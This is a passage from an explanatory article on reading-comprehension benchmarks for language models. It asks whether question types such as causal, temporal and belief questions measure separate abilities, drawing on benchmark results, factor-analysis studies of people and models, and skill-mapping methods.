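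"Hard" here also means that models did much worse than people, so a question that both find difficult doesn't count. In the study by Sugawara and colleagues, the types that were more common among the hard questions, such as logical ones, were no longer significantly harder when difficulty was measured by people's accuracy alone. The results therefore concern the weaknesses of models from about 2021 and are not evidence that logic questions are harder in general.

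### MRCEval and the filter on its items

The ranking of models nearly reverses on MRCEval's altered-fact passages. Of the 28 models that Ma and colleagues tested, Mistral-7B, a small open model, had the lowest overall score (33.4%) but the highest score on altered facts (52.0%). GPT-4o scored 55.9% overall and 12.0% on altered facts. With 200 items, chance can't explain the 40-point gap between the two models on altered facts.

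Ma and colleagues explain that larger models remember more facts and rely on them. This is plausible, since a model that has never learned whether wood is magnetic has no learned fact that conflicts with a passage saying it is. They also say that smaller models are better at reasoning, but their own results contradict this. Mistral-7B scored 30.4% on the reasoning items, while GPT-4o scored 69.5%.

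Comparing scores across skills is much less reliable than comparing models on one skill, partly because each skill's questions come from a different dataset. The altered-fact items keep the answer options from the original science exams, whereas GPT-4o wrote the wrong options for arithmetic, temporal reasoning and several other skills. Nobody knows whether GPT-4o is better or worse at rejecting wrong options it wrote itself.

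The other reason is the filter, which removed every item that all three small models got right. An invented example shows what this can do to the scores of a stronger model:

| | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| Items before the filter | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Items the strong model gets wrong | 50 | 250 |
| Its accuracy on all the items | 95% | 75% |
| Items that pass the filter | 100 | 500 |
| Of these, items the strong model gets wrong | 40 | 200 |
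| Its accuracy after the filter | 60% | 60% |

The strong model is 20 points better at skill A than at the other skill, but its scores on the two are equal after filtering. This is because the filter discarded 900 skill A items, nearly all of which the model could answer. With other numbers, the model could even score lower on the easier skill. A tester therefore can't infer from a score of 60% on MRCEval's temporal items how often a model fails on ordinary temporal questions.

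The filter may have lowered the score of GPT-4o, a relative of one of the three small models, but it can't explain the altered-fact results as a whole. DeepSeek-v3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have no close relative among the three, scored 9.0% and 16.0%, while Llama-3.1-8B, the successor of one of the three, scored 47.0%. Larger models of early 2025 do seem to have followed altered passages less often than small ones, though the percentages depend on the filter.

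### Whole novels

Most recent scores by type come from long stories, because models still make many errors on them. *NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for GPT-4, then one of the strongest models. *Storyline Trees* gives 2026 scores for Qwen3-30B using the paper's outline-based system. Neither model saw answer options.

| Label | GPT-4, 2024 | Qwen3-30B with outline, 2026 |
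|---|---|---|
| Evidence in one place | 63.9% | 66.3% |
| Evidence in a small detail | 37.6% | 59.2% |
| Evidence in several places | 32.8% | 30.5% |
| Plot | 65.9% | 67.3% |
| Character | 62.0% | 62.2% |
| Setting | 57.4% | 66.5% |
| Relation | 41.7% | 38.4% |
| Meaning | 32.4% | 54.1% |
| Times (how often something happens) | 21.2% | 22.4% |
| Span | 18.2% | 9.7% |

The columns can't show how much models improved in two years. GPT-4 could read only 128,000 tokens, so Wang and colleagues cut off the ends of longer novels, and the two studies used different models to judge the answers. But questions about how often something happens were very hard for both systems, and so were questions with evidence in several places.

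Every "times" and "span" question in NovelQA has its evidence in several places, and together they make up about 62% of the questions with scattered evidence. On the other scattered-evidence questions, GPT-4 averaged about 52%, with scores from 45% to 62% depending on the aspect. Excluding the "times" and "span" questions therefore shrinks its disadvantage on scattered evidence from 31 points to about 12. Much of the apparent difficulty with joining facts comes from counting events over a whole novel.

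Similarly, GPT-4's low overall score on "meaning" questions, 32.4%, came from the questions whose evidence was a small detail. It answered only 12.9% of those correctly, compared with 56.6% when the evidence was in one place and 61.8% when it was scattered. A researcher who saw only the overall score might conclude that GPT-4 couldn't interpret literature.

Wang and colleagues also made some question types hard on purpose. They first tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 and found that both had trouble with information spread over several chapters and with details that don't affect the main theme. They then designed question templates with these weaknesses in mind, and about half of the questions come from templates. The low scores on scattered evidence therefore confirm a known weakness, but it may come up less often when people ask about novels for other reasons.

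In some cases, the question format changes scores even more than the reasoning type does. GPT-4 answered 71.8% of the NovelQA questions correctly with four options and 46.9% without them. If it had guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, the options would have lifted its score to about 60%. The other 12 points probably come from recognising right answers it couldn't produce, or from ruling out wrong ones.

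### Film scripts

*STAGE* (2026) has 5,010 questions of six types about 151 English and Chinese film scripts, which average about 30,000 words. Models have to write their own answers. In the main test, a search program selects up to eight extracts from a script for the model to read. GPT-5.5 answered 62.5% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 61.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.2% and the open model Qwen3-235B 60.8%. These scores are within 1.7 percentage points of each other, even though the models come from four different companies.

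The fullest breakdown by type is for Qwen3-235B. Tian and colleagues, who also created the benchmark, compared six ways of supplying it with evidence. The table has ordinary search and their own system, Narrative Knowledge Weaver, which organises each script into events, episodes and storylines:

| Type | Questions | Ordinary search | Narrative Knowledge Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role and relation | 296 | 79.1% | 84.8% |
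| Character | 1,103 | 75.1% | 87.3% |
| Scene | 1,207 | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| Cause and motive | 1,041 | 53.4% | 64.4% |
| Narrative progression | 597 | 44.6% | 50.3% |
| Temporal | 766 | 36.2% | 53.4% |

Character questions and questions about roles and relations were the two easiest types for all six systems, whereas in *Possible Stories* character questions were the harder ones. The label "character" seems to cover different things in the two benchmarks. One character question about the film *Birthday Girl* concerns an encounter in a bathroom, and the right answer is an action stated in the text, that Nadia locks herself in with John. Many character questions in *Possible Stories* add a condition about someone's feelings and ask which ending fits it. A ranking of types from one benchmark may therefore be no guide to the ranking in another, even if the labels are the same.

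The order of the remaining types depends on the search system. With GraphRAG, a rival system, Qwen3-235B scored 36.0% on narrative progression and 29.6% on scenes. With HippoRAG, another rival, it scored 16.3% on progression and 46.4% on scenes. The scores by type therefore reflect both the model and its search system. Changing the search system also affected the overall score much more than changing the model did. With Qwen3-235B, replacing ordinary search with Narrative Knowledge Weaver raised the overall score by nearly 10 points, while replacing Qwen3-235B with GPT-5.5 raised it by less than two.

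Temporal questions were harder both to find evidence for and to answer once the evidence was found. *STAGE* marks the scenes that each answer depends on. The search found all of these scenes for only 182 temporal questions, about a quarter, compared with about two thirds of the other questions. Even on those 182, the four models answered only 45% to 49% correctly, compared with 71% to 73% on all questions with complete evidence. Better search would help with temporal questions, but much of the weakness would probably remain. Questions with complete evidence may also be simpler, in which case the remaining weakness would be larger than these scores suggest.

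The labels also overlap. In *Birthday Girl*, a temporal question asks how an interaction between John and Nadia began, and the right answer is that he greets her at the airport. A question about narrative progression asks what started the change in their relationship, and the answer is again their meeting at the airport. The common mistake on both questions was to name a later, often more dramatic event. Counting these as failures of two kinds of reasoning would make the errors look more varied than they are.

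### Short passages near the ceiling

Models make far fewer errors on short passages. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 96% on the Cambridge exams. On *Possible Stories*, a trained model had nearly matched people by 2022. The highest score to expect on a benchmark can be below 100%, since people scored only 94.0% on CosmosQA. Some of QuAIL's answers are faulty, so a score far above 90% there could even mean that a model had learned the writers' mistakes.

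Scores on somewhat longer texts are lower, but the texts may not be the reason. Tian and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on FairytaleQA, a set of expert-written questions about children's stories of around 2,000 words, and on *QuALITY*, whose texts average about 4,000 words. They gave the model extracts found by search instead of the full texts. Its best scores with any search system were 89.3% on FairytaleQA and 86.2% on *QuALITY*, but with ordinary search it scored only 64.2% on *QuALITY*. A current model can easily read 4,000 words in full, so these results partly measure how well the search program picks extracts.

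When a model answers almost every question correctly, its scores by type are nearly useless. GPT-5.5 made 30 errors on the Cambridge exams, which would average three or four per type if the questions were divided into nine types. With so few errors, a type with six would not be clearly harder than one with two.

### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether a model is worse at temporal questions than at causal ones, a tester needs to ask both types about the same passages, or at least passages of the same length and genre. QuAIL comes close to this, since each text has two questions of every type. The answer options also have to match, as the longest-option program shows.

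A tester could match a causal question with a temporal one by using the same passage and options for both. For the greenhouse story, the options could be four events: the temperature fell below zero, Lena spoke to her brother, he drove into town, and he bought a heater. "Which of these helped to kill the seedlings?" and "Which of these happened before Lena found the seedlings?" would then have the same right answer. But the other three events happened after the seedlings died, so a model could answer the causal question from the order of events alone. To prevent this, the tester would need a wrong option that happened before the seedlings died but didn't cause their death.

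Equalising difficulty is trickier, because two types that were equally hard in every respect would show no difference in scores. The tester should equalise only the difficulty unrelated to the type, such as rare words or a long distance between pieces of evidence. Filtering items by whether other models fail them makes the types less comparable, because it changes the difficulty of each type by a different and unknown amount.

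A tester also needs about 350 questions of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between scores of 60% and 70%, and about 1,400 for a gap half as large. QuAIL's test set has roughly 250 questions of each type, and MRCEval has at most 200. Only *STAGE* has well over 350 for most of its types.

Even these numbers are too optimistic if many questions share a passage. A model that misunderstands one film may get a dozen questions about it wrong, so those questions provide less evidence than a dozen about different films. *STAGE* allows for this by treating each film as a unit. For Qwen3-235B, it reports a gain from complete evidence of 26.7 points, give or take 7. Treating all 5,010 questions as independent would have given a margin of less than 3 points. Scores from novels need the same treatment, because thousands of questions may cover fewer than a hundred books.

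Finally, the tester needs to know how people do on each type, and a poor human baseline can mislead more than having none. *Possible Stories* compares three models with people on QuAIL's reworded questions and, taking human accuracy as 100%, finds that the models trail by 29.1 points. But on a sample of these questions, the alpha for agreement between Rogers and colleagues' volunteers and the answer key was only 0.61. If people choose the four options about equally often, that means two readers pick the same option about 71% of the time. The three models averaged 70.9%, so the gap would almost disappear if they were compared with those volunteers. On duration questions, the volunteers agreed no more than chance would predict. A model that matched the key on most of these questions would look far better than the volunteers, but its score would mainly show how well it had learned the habits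 of the people who wrote the questions.

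## Whether the types are separate abilities

If "causal" and "temporal" name different abilities, some readers should be good at one and poor at the other. Across readers, scores on one set of causal questions should correlate more strongly with scores on another causal set than with scores on temporal questions. One model's accuracy by type can't settle this, because every other model may show the same gap between types. Researchers need the scores of many readers on many questions, and they have analysed such scores for people since the 1940s and for language models since about 2023.

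### Finding abilities in a table of scores

Suppose two classes take four short tests, two with causal questions and two with temporal ones, each marked out of 10:

| Class | Reader | Causal 1 | Causal 2 | Temporal 1 | Temporal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ana | 9 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| First | Ben | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| First | Cai | 3 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| First | Dee | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Second | Eli | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
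| Second | Fay | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Second | Gus | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Second | Hana | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together, with 0 meaning no relation. In the first class, the two causal tests correlate at 0.92, and so do the two temporal tests, but the correlations between causal and temporal tests lie between −0.19 and 0.19. For example, Ana is good at causal questions and poor at temporal ones, and Cai is the reverse. In the second class, causal and temporal tests correlate at 0.96, slightly more than two tests of the same type do, so anyone can predict Eli's temporal score from his causal score.

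With dozens of tests, nobody can see such patterns by eye, so researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would reproduce the correlations. Each test has a loading on each factor. If the factors are uncorrelated, the loading is the correlation between the test and the factor, and researchers can calculate the correlation between two tests by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding up the products. The first class needs two factors. One is enough for the second class, because loadings of about 0.97 give correlations of 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.94.

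In factor analysis, the researcher names each factor by looking at which tests load highly on it and deciding what they have in common. Anything that makes scores correlate can produce a factor, including a shared passage or answer format, so a factor made up of temporal questions does not necessarily reflect an ability to reason about time.

### The dispute over Davis's tests

For *Fundamental Factors of Comprehension in Reading* (1944), the American test researcher Frederick Davis surveyed the literature for the skills that authorities considered most important. He chose nine, wrote multiple-choice questions for each, and ran a factor analysis on the correlations among the nine scores. Wright and Stenner write in *One Fish, Two Fish* that he reported establishing nine kinds of reading. But Davis had weighted the skills by their supposed importance before the analysis, so his factors depended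 partly on expert opinion.

Two years later the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who had developed much of factor analysis, fitted a single factor to the same correlations. He concluded in *Note on a reanalysis of Davis' reading tests* (1946) that one reading ability accounted for them. The remaining correlations were remarkably small for tests meant to measure nine skills, although three of the tests each measured something the others did not. Wright and Stenner consider it settled that reading is one ability. They compare it to a tree with one trunk that branches only at the top, into specialised vocabularies.

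Davis tried again in 1968, with eight skills and students in their last year of school. He checked whether each skill's scores contained something the other skills' scores could not predict, and concluded that five of the eight were distinguishable. Spearritt (1972), in *Identification of Sub-Skills of Reading Comprehension by Maximum Likelihood Factor Analysis*, reanalysed these results with newer methods. He could separate word knowledge and three other skills, but those three correlated so highly that they might mainly measure one ability.

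Davis and Spearritt could both be right. If two skills correlate at 0.9, they share 81% (0.9²) of the variation between readers. The other 19% may be enough to show that the skills are not identical, but it's a poor basis for telling a student she is good at one and weak at the other. Word knowledge is the clearest exception in these data, but it doesn't support separate reasoning types, since readers need vocabulary for questions of every type.

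### Question types in children's reading

Later researchers often assumed that there were separate kinds of comprehension and looked for the mental abilities behind each. *The Dimensions of Reading Comprehension in Dutch Children* (Muijselaar, Swart and colleagues, 2017) points out that these studies often did not test whether an ability's effects differed between kinds of comprehension. In a 2012 study by Eason and colleagues, for example, understanding inferential language had a significant effect on interpretation questions (0.17) and critical analysis questions (0.19), but not on initial understanding questions (0.11). The three effects are similar, and the study did not test whether they differed.

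Muijselaar and colleagues tested whether the types are separate abilities by giving 77 questions on several texts to 996 Dutch children, aged nine and a half on average. In their fullest model, a child's answer depends on general reading ability, on abilities specific to the type of text and question, and on the particular passage. The model has to include the passage because a child who knows a lot about its topic may do well on all its questions. Otherwise, causal questions that happened to share a passage could seem to measure a separate ability.

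A 2013 study by Basaraba and colleagues found separate dimensions for literal, inferential and evaluative questions. Researchers in a later study expected to find them too, but after they allowed for general ability, the types explained hardly any of the remaining differences between children. The children's scores on the separate types were unreliable and had little relation to their word reading speed, vocabulary or working memory.

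Basaraba and colleagues used only 20 questions, all on one text, so their factors may partly reflect which parts of the text the questions covered. The Dutch study is stronger evidence, especially because its result went against its researchers' expectations. However, its 77 questions include few of each type, so it doesn't rule out small separate abilities.

Another Dutch study looked for strengths and weaknesses in the components of reading rather than in question types. In *Profiling children's reading comprehension*, Gruhn, Segers and colleagues tested 275 pupils on spelling knowledge, vocabulary and connecting sentences, using the same texts they used to test overall comprehension. Answering a component question correctly was associated with better comprehension of the whole text. A single general ability would also produce that pattern, so the result does not show that the components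 are separate.

### A general factor in language models

Researchers apply factor analysis to language models by treating each model as a reader and each benchmark or task as a test. They usually find one large factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews a 2024 study in which Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 open models. They expected factors like those in theories of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing, but these factors did not fit the scores acceptably.

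Ilić and Gignac instead found one factor on which every test loaded heavily and a smaller one that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. The average loading on the large factor was 0.81. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, so the large factor explains about 66% on average, close to the 65.6% they report.

Kearns suspects that this factor mostly reflects model size, since larger models do better at almost everything. To test this, Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 groups of puzzles from *BIG-Bench Hard*. An ordinary factor analysis produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns then rescaled the scores to fit the S-shaped curve that accuracy tends to follow as models grow, and let size influence the factors directly. This analysis produced three factors instead, which accounted for 41%,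 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size.

The results only partly support that conclusion. When Kearns rescaled the scores but left size out of the model, the three factors were nearly the same as with size included (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling seems to have broken up the large factor. Removing the effect of size from each task's scores lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of what the tasks have in common but leaves a good deal unexplained.

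Two of the 19 tasks resemble reasoning types. Causal judgement loads on the same factor as detecting sarcasm and recognising humorous changes to names. Temporal sequences, which asks when someone could have been free during a day, loads on a different factor, along with keeping track of objects that people swap. With only one task of each kind, the analysis can't show that causal and temporal reasoning are separate abilities. If the first factor were causal reasoning, a second causal task should load on it too, but there was no such task to test this.

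### Eight skills from 44 tasks

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They call these factors skills and had two language models suggest names for them, such as "general language understanding" and "graduate-level reasoning".

Eight skills and one general factor may seem incompatible, but the same correlations can support both descriptions. Suppose a causal and a temporal test correlate at 0.64, and consider two sets of loadings:

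| Test | Skill A | Skill B | General ability | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Temporal | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.28 |

With skills A and B, the correlation is 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.64. With general ability and the contrast, it is 0.85 × 0.85 − 0.28 × 0.28, which is also 0.64. Each test relies mainly on its own skill in the first description, while in the second both rely mainly on the same ability and differ a little. The scores fit both descriptions equally well, so researchers have to choose between them. Maimon and colleagues assume that the skills are uncorrelated and prefer solutions in which each task has only a few high loadings. This makes the factors easier to name but spreads any general ability across them.

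In their results, reading tasks don't group by reasoning type. SQuAD loads at 0.85 on a factor they call document reading, retrieval and summarization. The two versions of HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts, load at 0.83 and 0.84 on the same factor. If combining facts were a separate ability, these loadings should differ more. News summaries also load on this factor, while BoolQ's yes/no questions about passages group with medical exam questions.

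The document factor may also reflect how the tasks were scored. Its eight leading tasks all require written answers, which Maimon and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-R1 grade. Tasks with fixed options, which they scored by standard metrics, lead most of the other factors. Dropping any one task or a random 30% of the models hardly changed the eight factors, but these checks would not reveal a consistent effect of the scoring method.

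### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that any measure of an ability should correlate strongly with other measures of the same ability (convergent validity) and less strongly with measures of different abilities (discriminant validity). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both conditions to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers say they measure and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly.

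The reasoning and knowledge benchmarks did not meet the discriminant condition, because rankings agreed about as well between the two groups as within each. Among the four groups of capability benchmarks (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization), only summarization was distinct from the others.

An analysis of single items pointed the same way. Desai and colleagues tested whether two separate abilities predicted models' answers on a pair of benchmarks better than one shared ability did. They measured this by AUC, the chance that the method gives a higher probability of a correct answer to an item a model got right than to one it got wrong. Using separate abilities improved AUC by 0.011 on average when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. The gain was 0.062 when a refusal benchmark, which tests whether a model declines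 harmful requests, was paired with an over-refusal benchmark, which tests whether it also declines harmless ones, so the method can detect real differences.

The comprehension group is much too small to test anything about reading. It started with BoolQ, NarrativeQA (questions about stories) and RAFT. Desai and colleagues dropped BoolQ because the best model scored little higher than the median one, which left only one pair to compare. RAFT is a set of text classification tasks, such as deciding whether a message is hate speech, so even perfect agreement between it and NarrativeQA would be weak evidence about how models answer questions on a passage. RAFT was the only comprehension benchmark left in the item analysis.

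Desai and colleagues also found that, among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing an answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as being meant to measure the same ability (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

Their bAbI results show how the effect of an answer format can be mistaken for a separate ability. They told models to answer in a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items require a two-step route, such as "west north". Models that followed the instruction got these items wrong, and 47 models scored zero on them. A researcher who reported scores by type would have concluded that nearly every model lacked path-finding, and a factor analysis might have separated path-finding from the other tasks.

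Desai and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike Muijselaar and colleagues, they did not remove general ability before comparing the groups. Strong models may do well on both reasoning and knowledge, which would hide smaller differences between the two. The failed discriminant condition therefore means that the groups share a great deal, but they could still differ in smaller ways.

### A table that links questions to skills

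Factor analysis starts from scores and leaves researchers to interpret the factors. A cognitive diagnosis model works the other way round, because researchers first decide which skills each question needs and then estimate which skills each reader has. They record their decisions in a table called a Q-matrix, with 1 for a skill the question needs and 0 for one it doesn't. The last two columns below, which are not part of the Q-matrix, show the answers of two invented models to questions about the greenhouse passage:

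| Question | Order | Cause | Belief | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Lena find the seedlings before or after she spoke to her brother? | 1 | 0 | 0 | Right | Right |
| Why did the seedlings die? | 0 | 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| Did the seedlings die before or after the temperature fell? | 1 | 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| What does her brother think killed the seedlings? | 0 | 1 | 1 | Wrong | Wrong |

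Model Y got the other three questions right, so it probably can't track beliefs. Model X seems to handle order but not causes. Its wrong answer about the brother doesn't show whether it can track beliefs, because the question also needs causal reasoning. A tester would have to add a question that needs only the belief skill to find out, such as "Does her brother know that the door was open?" If the table had a 0 for cause in the last row, the same wrong answer would suggest that model X can't track beliefs.

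Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLEVAL*, built such a table for 9,523 items from five benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini described the skills each question needed, and a program grouped its 13,276 different descriptions into 100 skills. A neural network then learned to predict the answers of 3,811 models. The network compares a model's mastery of each listed skill with how difficult the question is in that skill, and greater mastery can never lower the predicted chance of a right answer.

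Three annotators accepted 83.6% of a sample of 780 links between skills and questions, with a kappa of 0.715. They judged only the links in the table, so their review could not detect skills that GPT-4o-mini had missed.

The profiles were stable across repeated training runs. Estimates for the same skill correlated at 0.96, compared with roughly zero for a method without a skill table. Every run used the same table, so this is evidence that the table keeps each skill's meaning fixed, but a table with poorly chosen skills could also give stable profiles.

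SkillEval's predictions don't show that there are 100 separate abilities either. On questions that had appeared in training, a traditional model that gives each language model a single overall ability reached an AUC of 0.86, while SkillEval reached 0.82. The comparison is uneven because the traditional model learns each question's difficulty from the answers, while SkillEval estimates it from the wording, so only SkillEval can predict answers to new questions. A better test would merge SkillEval's 100 skills into one and leave the rest of it unchanged. If the predictions hardly changed, the separate skills would be adding little.

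### What a test within reading would need

SkillEval includes no standard reading benchmark. The closest is MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. The other studies of language models score whole benchmarks or tasks, which differ in passages, format and scoring as well as in reasoning, and any of these differences can lower the correlation between two sets of scores. Scores can also correlate highly when the types of reasoning are separate abilities, because two benchmarks with the same mix of causal and temporal questions would rank models similarly either way.

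QuAIL would suit the design Muijselaar and colleagues used, since each of its texts has two questions of every type. A tester could put one causal and one temporal question about each text into each half of the test, give both halves to many models, and compare the correlations within and across types after allowing for general ability. The models would have to vary widely in accuracy and come from many families, since versions of the same model tend to make similar mistakes.

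In Ma and colleagues' results, the model with the lowest overall score did best on altered-fact passages. One general ability can't easily explain this, which hints that reading involves some separate abilities. But following such a passage may have little to do with reasoning.

### Types as a checklist

Question types can be useful in a benchmark even if they aren't separate abilities. Correlations depend on how readers compare with one another, regardless of how well they do. If three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on factual questions and 40%, 50% and 60% on belief questions, the correlation is 1, and a factor analysis would find a single ability. But a benchmark without belief questions would report the best model's 90% and leave out the 40% of belief questions it gets wrong.

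Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs, including heart rate and breathing. The signs don't have to correlate for the total to be useful, and doctors would still check a baby's breathing even if it correlated with the other signs. A reading test could likewise include causal, temporal and belief questions because a good reader should be able to answer all of them.

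Researchers can also use a list of abilities to look for gaps. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, sorted 15,934 papers on language models by 14 areas of ability, with 91 narrower skills. Reasoning was a main subject of 21.3% of the papers, while six areas each appeared in fewer than 2%. Fang and colleagues say their areas are not meant to be mutually exclusive, but readers can still see which ones researchers have neglected.

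A checklist of reasoning types needs labels that annotators can apply consistently and a reason for including each type, such as what a legal-aid tool has to get from a document. It doesn't need low correlations between scores on different types. But anyone who presents those scores as a profile of a model's strengths and weaknesses does need evidence of low correlations, because a profile implies that a model can be strong in one type and weak in another.
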